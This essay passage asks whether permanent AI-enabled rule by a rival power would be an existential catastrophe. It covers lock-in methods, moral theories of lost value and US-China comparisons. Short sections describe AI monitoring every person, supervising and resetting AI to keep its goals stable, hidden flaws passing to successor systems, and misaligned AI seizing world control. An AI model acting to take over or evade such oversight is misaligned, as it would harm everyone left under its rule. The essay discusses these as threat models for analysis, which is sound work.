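Other AI systems would have to act on the answers, and keeping those systems stable would be harder. They would need to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals even if every computer worked perfectly. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest resetting systems often to a well-tested state, and having systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. The regime could also give many copies of a system the same evidence in different orders to see whether they reached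 the same judgement. If an idea kept causing trouble, the regime could stop anyone from studying it or, in the extreme, halt all work on philosophy and technology.

Automated enforcement, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei also expect, would leave no human supporters who could desert, and a popular revolt would face a vastly more powerful regime. The paper considers assigning one AI to watch each person so that the regime could catch any revolt early. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of world output. According to the paper, much less surveillance would probably be enough, so long as the regime could stop people from building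 weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force or escaping into space.

Natural disasters would threaten such a regime less than they threaten people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do worldwide damage mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and AI systems running on nuclear power would need neither sunlight nor crops. The regime's machinery could even survive an eruption that killed all its subjects.

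MacAskill adds that rulers who could design new people, digital or biological, could make them loyal from the start, which would make most of this policing unnecessary. He thinks the population of such a dictatorship would be much more likely to endorse it than to secretly hate it, as people do in *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that all this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think the arguments about storage and outside disruption are solid but are less sure that AI could be given stable goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing.

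### Whether the rulers would control their AI

All of these methods require AI that does what the rulers intend, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has solved this alignment problem. A regime that had handed its army, police and courts to AI could lose power to those systems if they turned out to have goals of their own, whereas a coup by human generals would at least leave other humans in charge.

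Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem. It could use AI of about human ability and ban anything stronger. It could test its AI with slow and expensive methods, because no competitor would be forcing it to hurry. The AI would not need to share the regime's values exactly, because the regime might accept a small misunderstanding of them if it never had to hand over power again.

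The rival gains these advantages only after it has won. Before that, in this scenario, it is racing to build the world's most capable AI and has a strong incentive to cut corners on testing. If the systems it wins with have a hidden flaw, and it uses them to inspect their successors, the flaw could pass to all of them. The later safeguards therefore depend on starting with a trustworthy system.

If the rulers lost control, however, their subjects would probably not be free. According to the paper, AI with the wrong goals would probably rule the world instead. So although the failure of alignment is a good reason to doubt that the regime would last, it gives little reason to expect a recovery.

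The rulers are another source of instability. If they keep the power to change course, the regime lasts only as long as they want it to. A ruler who lived for a million years would have 10,000 centuries in which to grow bored, quarrel with an ally or reconsider. To keep the chance of reform below 1 in 7,600 per century, the rulers might have to make the regime impossible for anyone to change, including themselves. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that perhaps almost no one would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change.

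MacAskill gives some reasons why rulers might make their rule permanent. People may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and a zealot could choose to make his faith unshakeable. Even without such editing, a dictator who never had to hear an opposing argument might not reconsider much. Rulers might also fear that leaving the future open would let somebody worse take over. These motives are plausible, but they don't justify assuming that victory would naturally lead to permanent rule.

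### Competition and decay

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lock in the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but is less sure that it could remove competition between societies. Another government can still attack a government that has firm control of its own people.

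He takes this objection from a critique on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. The critique describes a future in which populations grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly to survive. What people or their rulers want then matters less than what helps a society compete. Karnofsky replies that competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could be too hard to attack.

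Assadi makes the most general version of the case. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won fights over territory and their way of life spread. He thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defenders could stop this from happening again.

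The regime already has a world government, so competition can bring it down only if its unity fails. Assadi reports in a note that Hanson has suggested how this could happen. Organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to "rot" as they age, and a world government without competitors might do the same. Error correction only partly solves this, because it keeps a program exactly as it was, and an unchanged program can become useless when the things around it change. The regime could respond by keeping everything else the same too, but it would then give up whatever progress might have helped it survive.

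Assadi also points out that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will support life. If the future lasts a billion years, the regime's chance of collapse would have to be below about 1 in 7.6 million per century for it to remove half of the future's value. Nobody has enough evidence to be confident that the chance is that low. So the longer someone thinks the future could be, the more reason they have to doubt that the regime would last long enough.

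The critics' argument is less reassuring than it first appears, because if the regime broke up into competing states, the result might be an evolutionary future rather than a recovery. Competition makes it less likely that one set of rulers will last forever, but it doesn't make people more likely to get what they want. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, but thinks it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

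### One country, the Earth and space

A regime's scale affects how long it can last and how much it can destroy. A government that used AI to secure itself in only one country would still face foreign armies, foreign ideas and Caplan's dilemma. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, nevertheless suggests that permanent rule over one great power may be the likeliest way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such rule would rarely be an existential catastrophe on the invented scale. If the country accounted for a fifth of the future's value and its government destroyed nine tenths of that, the loss would be 18%. For the loss to reach 50% at the same rate of destruction, the country would need to account for about 56% of the future's value.

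The case for permanence is strongest for a regime that rules the whole Earth, because no outsiders remain to challenge it. But a stagnant regime that never left would die with the planet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that plants and animals will die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, and that the sun will probably consume the Earth in seven or eight billion. The regime would also have to stop everyone else from leaving, because a colony beyond its reach could grow into a rival.

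In space, distance makes central control impossible, since a message takes years to reach another star and millions of years to reach another galaxy. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in could survive this if each expedition carried an identical copy of the regime's values and fixed rules for settling disputes between branches that later met. Assadi describes the opposite possibility, in which settlers who care only about spreading gradually displace all others, including any still loyal to the regime.

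If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, MacAskill argues, whoever is strongest when settlement begins could keep most of the universe's resources indefinitely. Sending small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The rival would then need to hold Earth only long enough to launch them. If its government on Earth were overthrown a century later, its AI systems would still rule nearly everywhere else.

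## How much value would be lost under different moral views

Life might be tolerable even under a regime that held most of the reachable universe. The regime's permanence determines how long the loss lasts, but the size of the loss also depends on what life is like under the regime and on what makes a future good. Philosophers disagree a great deal about that last question.

This section assumes the regime is permanent and considers three versions of it. Under the *miserable regime*, most people live in fear, hunger and forced labour, and their lives are not worth living. Under the *comfortable regime*, everyone has good food, housing, medicine and entertainment, but officials decide where people live, what work they do, what they may read and whom they may marry. The *permissive regime* is just as comfortable and mostly leaves people alone in private. They choose their own jobs, partners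 and religion, but nobody may try to change the government or the official moral code, and both stay as they were when the rival took control. Which version a particular state would create is a separate question.

### What a score means

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines amounts of value using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the worse one. So if the regime scores 6 and the future without it scores 60, a guarantee of the regime is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the future without it and a 90% chance of near-term extinction.

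This gives readers a way to test their own views. Anyone who would prefer a coin toss between a free future and extinction to the certainty of the regime scores the regime below 30 and, at a threshold of 50%, regards it as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably choose the coin toss over the miserable regime but not over the permissive one. These reactions aren't very reliable, though. Someone may refuse the toss because they picture their own family dying, which is a tiny part of what would be lost in extinction if the future is long.

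### Totals and averages

The total view ranks futures by the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, explains that the zero point is usually the level at which life becomes worth living. Suppose that a life in a free civilisation has a wellbeing of 12, a life under the permissive regime 10, under the comfortable regime 6, and under the miserable regime −20. To keep the sums simple, let 60 stand for a free civilisation that survives. Suppose also that the regime has only a fifth as many people, perhaps because its rulers don't want settlers they might lose control of. Then:

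score = 60 × (people under the regime ÷ people without it) × (their wellbeing ÷ 12)

The comfortable regime scores 60 × 1/5 × 6/12, or 6. The permissive regime scores 10 and the miserable one −20. All three are existential catastrophes if the threshold is a 50% loss of value. The miserable regime is also worse than extinction, because it loses 80 points and extinction would lose 60.

On the total view, most of the value lost under the permissive regime is the value of people who never live. If the regime had as many people as the free civilisation, it would score 50 and lose only a sixth of the value. So on this view, a regime's policy on settling space could matter more than whether its subjects are free.

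The total view implies that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which every life is only barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a regime whose people each had a wellbeing of 1 would be better than the free civilisation if it had more than 12 times as many people. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and argue that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. Others subtract a fixed amount, the "critical level", from each person's wellbeing before adding it up. At a critical level of 6, each life under the comfortable regime adds nothing, so the regime is as bad as extinction. At any higher level, it is worse than extinction, even though its subjects are glad to be alive.

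The average view ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If past lives averaged zero and future people greatly outnumber past ones, the permissive regime scores 50, the comfortable regime 30 and the miserable regime −100. The comfortable regime loses exactly half of the free future's value, which just misses the threshold. But the result depends on how well people have lived so far. If past lives averaged 7, the comfortable regime would pull the average down, so extinction would be better.

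That is hard to believe, and the average view has a worse problem, which Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. If 100 people have a wellbeing of 12, adding 100 comfortable people at 6 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten miserable people at −20 lowers it only to about 9.1. On the average view, it is therefore better to create ten people in misery than a hundred in comfort. "Variable value" theories give extra people less weight as the population grows. They resemble the total view for small populations and typically the average view for large ones, so they share much of this problem when applied to a regime with a huge population.

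Putting a ceiling on value also limits how much the number of people matters, because a world in which everyone has a good life is then already close to the best possible. The comfortable regime, which scored 6 on the total view, might score 50 on this view, with the same people and the same comforts. It would lose 10 points out of 60, or a sixth, and would not be an existential catastrophe.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

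Many people think morality is about benefiting people and gives no reason to create more of them. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Views built on this idea are called person-affecting, and they make the regime surprisingly hard to evaluate.

A takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, nobody alive under the regime would have existed without it, so if a person's life is worth living, it is hard to say that the regime made her worse off. This is called the non-identity problem, and it seems to imply that the regime harms only the people alive when it takes over and the few born later who would have been born anyway.

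On some person-affecting views, only people who already exist count, or only those who will exist whatever we choose. Whether a regime was permanent would then hardly matter, since one that lasted a single lifetime would do nearly all the harm that counted. Greaves objects by comparing a future in which everyone has a blissful life with one in which a different set of people all have hellish lives. If only existing people count, the two futures are equally good, which is absurd. The choice between a free civilisation and the miserable regime is very nearly the same.

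Actualism counts everyone who will in fact exist. If the free civilisation comes about, its people count, and the comfortable regime would have been worse. If the comfortable regime comes about, its subjects count, and they are better off than they would have been in a free world that never contained them. Actualism therefore implies that whichever future happens is the better one, but a theory's verdict on a dictatorship should not depend on whether the dictator wins.

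Creating a person can't always be exactly as good as not creating them, according to an argument that Greaves credits to the philosopher John Broome. If creating someone with a wellbeing of 6 and creating the same person with a wellbeing of 12 were each exactly as good as creating nobody, the two lives would be equally good, which they plainly aren't. Some philosophers conclude that worlds with different populations can't be compared, but then nobody could say that a free civilisation was better than the miserable regime.

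A more promising approach matches people in one future with counterparts in the other. A comfortable subject with a welfare of 6 falls short of her counterpart at 12, and that shortfall counts against the regime even though they are different people. Because the regime has a smaller population, some free people have no counterpart, and they don't count. If the regime has a fifth as many people, the loss is 60 × 1/5 × 6/12, or 6 points on the total view's scale, compared with 54 on the total view.

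Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that preventing existential catastrophes other than extinction is immensely important on nearly all plausible moral views. In *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Michael Aird replies that the stakes are far smaller if only the quality of people's lives matters, which might make more predictable work, such as near-term animal welfare, a higher priority. Aird seems right, since someone with a person-affecting view can strongly condemn a dystopian regime without believing that almost everything of value is at stake.

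### When extinction is the wrong benchmark

Greaves's definition uses extinction as a benchmark. For an event to be an existential catastrophe, it must be about as bad as humanity's premature extinction, or worse. In symbols, with V for the expected value of the future:

V(without the event) − V(with the event) > α × [V(without the event) − V(extinction)]

where α is the threshold, such as 50%. This works if extinction would be enormously bad, but not everyone thinks so.

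Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes disagreement about the value of continued human survival. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or any more conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because we torment so many animals. Derek Parfit was more hopeful, but wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good.

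Views that give extra weight to suffering can easily lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a free life's wellbeing of 12 consists of 15 units of happiness minus 3 of suffering, and a comfortable subject's 6 consists of 7 units of happiness minus 1 of suffering, because people who can't take risks get hurt less. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, a free life is worth 15 − 15 = 0 and a comfortable subject's life is worth 7 − 5 = 2, so the comfortable regime is better than freedom. On a stricter view that counts only suffering, extinction would be better than either.

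For anyone with such views, the formula gives the wrong results. If the free future is worth no more than extinction, the right-hand side is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse is an existential catastrophe. If the free future is worth less than extinction, the formula can classify an improvement as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the free future is worth −10, extinction is worth 0, and α is 50%, so the right-hand side is −5. An event that raised the future's value to −7 would involve a "loss" of −3, which is greater than −5.

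Greaves leaves open what should replace the benchmark in such cases. For someone who doesn't mind extinction because people harm animals, she suggests basing the benchmark only on the value of human lives. Someone with a person-affecting view could compare the loss with the gap between a very good life for everyone and a life barely worth living. By that measure, people under the comfortable regime lose half of what they could have had, and people under the permissive regime lose a sixth. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could ask how close the regime comes to a world in which most people are in severe pain.

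A regime that made its subjects miserable would be terrible on any sensible moral view. People who think that adding miserable lives makes the world worse, but adding happy lives doesn't make it better, have more reason to fear such a regime than extinction. Aird says that if he held such a view, he would probably focus on dystopias and risks of vast suffering. The same view gives almost no reason to prevent a comfortable regime whose subjects all have lives worth living.

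Counting animals and digital minds may change these verdicts. Mogensen points out that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for how we would treat any digital minds that we come to regard as tools. A rival regime could keep every human comfortable while running huge numbers of miserable digital workers, and so could a free civilisation. Either society would be miserable on any moral view that counts those workers.

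### Freedom, self-government and achievement

So far, a lack of freedom has mattered only if it makes people's lives go worse, which depends on what wellbeing is. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the main theories mostly agree in practice today, because money, health and education help people on all of them. The theories could disagree about an advanced civilisation. If wellbeing is pleasure, a comfortable regime could use drugs or engineering to make its subjects happier than free people. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the regime could teach its subjects to want what they get. If knowledge, friendship and autonomy are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, blissful subjects who never direct their own lives might have little wellbeing.

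Someone may also value freedom for its own sake. Whether a regime counts as an existential catastrophe can then depend on whether freedom adds to the value of other things or multiplies it. Suppose the value of the future depends on comfort, personal freedom and self-government, and a free civilisation rates 1 on each. The permissive regime rates 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. If the three add up with equal weight, it keeps 63% of the free future's value and scores 38, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. If they multiply, it keeps 19% and scores 11, so it is one. The comfortable regime rates 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. It scores 22 if the values add and about 0.5 if they multiply, so it is an existential catastrophe either way.

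Multiplying the value of comfort by the value of freedom makes sense if comfort loses most of its worth without freedom, as people often say. But when freedom is near zero, multiplying implies that life in the worst prisons and life under the kindest dictatorship are both worth about nothing, which is an extreme view. Adding the two values seems closer to what most people believe when they compare actual countries.

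The loss of achievement is harder to judge. A regime might build great telescopes, settle other planets and prove theorems that a free society never would, though AI might do most of the discovering in either future. Someone who values such things wherever they come from might rate the regime's achievements highly. If achievement matters only when people pursue goals they chose themselves, the comfortable regime has very little of it.

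The permissive regime's main defect is that nobody can correct its moral mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to their victims. A permissive regime founded in 1700 might have preserved all of these wrongs, and one founded this century would preserve our current moral mistakes. Its subjects might never complain because they would share those mistakes.

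### Hanoi everywhere, forever

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argued that automation could make dictatorship the normal form of government again by reducing the value of people's labour. In the discussion that followed, he added that this need not be a dystopia for most people. He said that the average resident of Hanoi lives in a one-party state but doesn't think she is living in a catastrophe.

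Aird replied that a future in which everywhere was basically like present-day Hanoi forever would very plausibly be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's or Ord's definition, given some plausible moral and empirical views. His claim was about how much better the future could have been, and he stressed that he was not calling Hanoi awful by today's standards.

On the total view, a world that stayed like Hanoi forever would be an existential catastrophe if a vast and flourishing civilisation is a realistic prospect. But so would a world that stayed like Copenhagen, because Ord's point about locking in the present state of civilisation applies equally to both. If the best futures are thousands of times better than any existing city, the difference between Denmark's government and Vietnam's barely affects how much value is lost. The Hanoi example is therefore less relevant to dictatorship than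 it seems, and anyone who finds it convincing because Vietnam isn't a democracy is relying on a different argument.

The word "forever" also changes the example, because a Hanoi in which nothing could ever change again would lack one of the best things about the real city, its ability to improve. Life there is attractive partly because it has been improving, and it has improved partly because the ruling party changed its economic policy in 1986.

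### Whether a free future would be much better

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most moral views, it is very hard to reach a future nearly as good as the best one available. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war, hardly any animal suffering and a restored natural world. They think even this future could lose most of the value that humanity could have achieved.

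About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Coming close to the best possible outcome would also require putting the resources of all those galaxies to almost exactly the right use, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

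Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views that put a ceiling on value don't avoid this problem. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to what we do. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things have separate limits, a tiny proportion of suffering across billions of galaxies can cancel nearly all the good. The views they call "easygoing" subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. On such a view, adding a single star system's utopia to a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things would make that future mostly great, which they find implausible.

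Their argument is a reason to doubt a score of 50 for the comfortable regime, since that score requires an easygoing view, but it isn't decisive. They admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, since it means preferring a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of many worlds that seem wonderful. Someone who firmly rejects that gamble has some reason to doubt the theories that recommend it, even without a better theory.

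They also offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves only about 3% of the maximum value, and a future better than three quarters of the others achieves 3.4%. A single very low factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent world, and a permanent ban on moral change could easily produce one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures of negative value. This is a serious gap here because the miserable regime is one of those futures.

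In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, even without any pain.

A free civilisation would also find the best futures hard to reach, so none of this yet shows that the regime would destroy much value. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 510, and a free civilisation has a 10% chance of reaching it and otherwise ends up with a future worth 10. Its expected value is 51 + 9, or 60. Replacing it with a permissive regime worth 10 would lose 50 points, or 83% of that expected value, even though the free civilisation would do no better nine times out of ten. If the chance of reaching the best future were only 1%, the free civilisation's expected value would be 15, and the same regime would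 lose only a third of it.

If only a narrow range of possible futures would be great, the case against a mild regime depends on whether free people are reasonably likely to pursue one of those futures and achieve it. Open argument and the freedom to experiment give them some advantage over rulers who have forbidden both. The size of this advantage is unknown, and Moorhouse and MacAskill leave that question for a later essay.

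### Stating a verdict under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain of any of these views, so one response is to average the scores, weighting each by one's credence in that view. If someone gives equal credence to the total view, under which the comfortable regime scores 6, and a view with a low ceiling, under which it scores 50, the average is 28. The loss is then 53%, so the regime narrowly counts as an existential catastrophe.

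A point on one view may not be worth the same as a point on another. Setting extinction at 0 and the free future at 60 on both views assumes that the same amount is at stake between those two outcomes on each. If the total view's points are worth ten times as much, the average loss rises to 83%. If the other view's points are worth ten times as much, it falls to 23%. Neither view provides a way to determine which ratio is right.

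Moorhouse and MacAskill give a good reason not to set each moral view's scale by extinction and the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best possible future much better on the total view. Under that method, someone comparing options of a known size would therefore have had to cut the total view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give more weight to views that set no upper limit on value, but they draw no firm conclusion.

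One common approach to moral uncertainty is to maximise expected value across moral theories. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that, on this approach, the total and critical-level views increasingly decide the matter as the number of lives at stake grows, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. If a trillion good lives are at stake on the total view and nothing is at stake on a rival view, a 1% credence in the total view still makes the expected loss equivalent to ten billion lives. The comfortable regime would therefore count as an existential catastrophe for almost anyone who didn't dismiss the total view entirely. Aird notes that some people regard this as a problematic kind of fanaticism. It is at least a strange way to settle what a term means, since the verdict would come from a theory the speaker rejects.

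An answer is more informative if it specifies the kind of regime and the moral views on which it would be an existential catastrophe, with any credences given separately. For example, "A permanent regime of mass misery would be an existential catastrophe on nearly every view. A comfortable one would be on the total view, but not on the view that a good life for everyone is nearly as good as the future could be. I think the total view is 40% likely to be right." The 40% is a credence in a moral theory, not the probability that the regime will arise. Specifying the views also makes the moral assumptions explicit, as Cremer and Kemp recommend.

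The table below uses a threshold of 50% and the invented figures above. "Yes" means that the permanent regime would be an existential catastrophe.

| Moral view | Miserable regime | Comfortable regime | Permissive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, with a fifth as many people | Yes (−20) | Yes (6) | Yes (10) |
| Critical-level view, with a critical level of 6 and a fifth as many people | Yes (−52) | Yes (0) | Yes (8) |
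| Average view, if past lives averaged zero | Yes (−100) | Just misses (30) | No (50) |
| A good life for all is nearly enough | Yes (below 0) | No (50) | No (above 50) |
| Person-affecting view with counterparts, measured against a life barely worth living | Yes | Just misses (half lost) | No (a sixth lost) |
| Suffering-focused view, measured against a world of severe pain | Yes | No, if there is little suffering | No, if there is little suffering |
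| Freedom and self-government add to comfort | Yes | Yes (22) | No (38) |
| Freedom and self-government multiply the value of comfort | Yes | Yes (about 0.5) | Yes (11) |

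## Whether it matters that the power is a rival

None of these verdicts depends on which country runs the regime. But the public warnings are about a rival winning, so they may partly reflect loyalty to the speaker's own country. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the EA Forum, OscarD (2025) asks whether his own preference for an American lead in AI is just selfish. He isn't American, but he has many American friends and finds the United States culturally closer to Australia than China is.

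### Bad for us and bad for everyone

The definitions of existential catastrophe concern the value of humanity's whole future, so they call for an impartial judgement, one that gives everyone affected the same weight. A partial judgement gives extra weight to some people because of their relation to the speaker, such as family members or fellow citizens. That is acceptable in other contexts, such as when a mother saves her own child first.

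How bad a future is for Americans doesn't determine whether it is an existential catastrophe. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a rival's victory permanently halved the wellbeing of every American and left everyone else unaffected, the future would lose about 2% of its value on the total view. That would be a national disaster but nowhere near an existential catastrophe. A permanent American dictatorship that treated Americans very well and made everyone else miserable would be an existential catastrophe, even though many Americans might welcome it.

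Some of the losses people fear from a rival's victory would be losses only from their own point of view. If everyone's descendants spoke Mandarin, English speakers might mourn their language, as Mandarin speakers might in the reverse case. Someone who values cultural variety could impartially regret either outcome, but would have no reason to regret one more than the other.

Impartial reasoning can also lead to uncomfortable conclusions. OscarD thinks China's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs, though deeply tragic, would hardly affect the total value of a future containing trillions of people, since most of them would be culturally Han Chinese. This is true only if persecution stays confined to small groups, and a government's treatment of minorities is evidence of how it would treat anyone else who got in its way, including future digital minds.

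### Swapping the countries

A swap test can show whether a verdict is partial. The speaker judges a regime described in full, including what people may say, how the rulers keep power and how long their rule lasts, and then judges the same regime with a different country in charge. If the verdict stays the same, it was about the institutions, but if it changes, the speaker is either being partial or relying on some belief about the two countries that the description left out.

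In the comfortable regime, officials decide where people live, what they read and whom they marry. It scored 6 on the total view, and it would still score 6 if the officials worked in Washington instead of Beijing and everyone's life went just as well or badly as under Beijing. Americans couldn't vote out either group of officials, though some might find the ones in Washington easier to bear.

The swap test is only about how bad an American dictatorship would be. People often reply that America would never create one, which may be right but is a claim about likelihood.

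The description should include what the rulers want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatical movements could shape the far future, argues that rulers' ultimate aims may matter more than their political system once AI lets them carry those aims out. A theocracy that wants to torment unbelievers forever would be far worse than a dictatorship that wants economic growth, even if both had the same police and neither held elections. That would be true wherever either government was based.

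Taiwan and Korea come close to the opposite experiment, in which the culture stays the same and the institutions change. OscarD points out that Taiwan shares much of its heritage with mainland China but does much better on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation, so he blames the CCP's system of government rather than "Chinese values". The contrast is even starker in Korea, where, according to the essay on fanaticism, nearly half of North Koreans are malnourished and South Koreans are more than 20 times wealthier. These aren't clean experiments, since the two sides also had different allies and trading partners, but the gaps are very large.

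Taiwan also shows why permanence matters. It was a one-party state under martial law until 1987. If its rulers had locked in their system in 1960, people today would cite Taiwan as an example of what dictatorship does to a Chinese society.

### Three baselines

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline, the future with which the regime is compared. There are three obvious choices.

One baseline is the best achievable future, which is close to what Bostrom and Ord mean by potential. In the earlier example that future was worth 80, so a regime worth 6 loses 74 points. This baseline sets a high standard for every power, since even a world that stayed like Copenhagen forever could count as an existential catastrophe.

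Another baseline is the future now expected without the regime, worth 60, which is the natural choice for expected-value definitions. The more likely free countries are to go wrong too, the lower this figure and the smaller the loss from the regime.

The last baseline is the future in which one's own side has the same AI lead. Its value depends on what that side would do with so much power.

| Baseline | Its value | Loss if the regime is worth 6 |
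|---|---|---|
| Best achievable future | 80 | 74 (about 93%) |
| Future now expected without the regime | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Same lead, and one's own side stays free | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Same lead, with an even chance that one's own side sets up a dictatorship worth 6 | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Same lead, and one's own side sets up a dictatorship worth 7 | 7 | 1 (14%) |

In the last row, the regime is hardly worse than the alternative, but it is still an existential catastrophe by the first baseline. Similarly, if two burglars are each about to empty a house, the owner has little reason to care which gets there first but still loses everything.

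The last row is a problem for Greaves's formula, which subtracts the value of the future with an event from its value without the event. If one's own side would certainly have set up a dictatorship worth 7 had the rival failed, the rival's takeover lowers the future's value by only one point. Under the formula, the takeover is therefore not an existential catastrophe, even though nearly all of the future's value is gone. The solution is to apply the formula to the wider event that *somebody* gains permanent and unaccountable control. Without that event the future is worth 60, so the loss is about nine tenths whoever wins.

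The third baseline is the right one for choosing between two possible winners, but people often use it unfairly, comparing their hopes for their own side with their worst fears about the other. A rival's lead might not produce the regime at all. Suppose a free future is worth 60 and a dictatorship 6, and that one's own side would have a 50% chance of staying free and the rival a 20% chance of becoming equally free. One's own lead is then worth 33 and the rival's 16.8, which is 49% less. If the rival's chance were only 5%, its lead would be worth 8.7, or 74% less. The choice therefore depends on how each side would probably behave, and the evidence about that is much weaker than the confident public debate suggests.

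### What rule by the Chinese Communist Party might lose

OscarD's case for preferring an American lead is unusual because he expects life under the CCP to be fairly good. He takes a broadly utilitarian view, and says that prospect would look considerably worse to anyone who valued democracy or human rights for their own sake.

He thinks repression might ease. Rulers police speech partly because they fear losing power, and if everyone knew nobody could overthrow them, they would have less to fear from protest. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent. He also thinks superintelligence might make central planning work well enough to compete with markets, or at least avoid another disaster like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive of 1958, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

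He admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. The first point is a serious problem for his prediction, since rulers may police people because they enjoy obedience or believe in their doctrine, and those motives would remain after any threat ended.

Even so, he expects a future under the CCP to miss most of the value that humanity could achieve. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, he thinks an excellent future could be vastly better than a fairly good one. Reaching it may take moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and if there is a moral truth, he thinks it will look strange by the standards of every current ideology. He expects a liberal society with many competing views to find such ideas more easily than a society where one or a few party leaders hold nearly all the power.

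Part of his evidence is weak. He has the impression that most recent moral progress began in the West, and notes that the philosophies he finds most convincing, including utilitarianism and longtermism, are much more prominent there. But a person raised in another tradition would measure progress by different philosophies. China also has its own history of radical moral ideas, and followers of the philosopher Mozi were arguing for equal concern for everyone more than 2,000 years ago. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI* have a similar disagreement about animals. One writes that China has practically no concept of animal welfare, and another replies that Buddhists credited animals with sentience long before the idea was popular in the West.

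His argument for open debate is much better because it doesn't assume that Western values are the right ones. It passes the swap test because it counts equally against a permanent American government that nobody may criticise. It therefore supports open institutions, and gives a reason to prefer America only while America has them.

### Who would want to create a hell?

A reader of OscarD's post objected that the West has also produced far worse moral ideas, such as eternal punishment for sinners. If rulers who believed in hell controlled a superintelligence, they might try to create a hell. A member of a team that had surveyed people about eternal punishment replied that about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported it, compared with about 10–14% of Americans.

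*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the original account of the survey, which covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One survey statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were about having, or personally creating, a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

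To count as consistently supporting a statement, respondents had to agree with it, choose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and say that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. By this measure, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Consistent support for the other two statements was 7–11% in the first group of countries and 16–24% in the second.

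These figures come from only 1,084 people, about a third of the original sample. The team removed anyone who failed an attention check, didn't claim to have answered with complete honesty, or gave an impossible age. It also removed people whose answers were inconsistent, for instance by implying that 60% of humanity deserves extremely happy lives and 60% deserves endless pain. Stricter rules, which left 748 people, produced similar but somewhat less punitive results. Only 13% of respondents in Pakistan remained after the filtering, so the low figure there is weak evidence.

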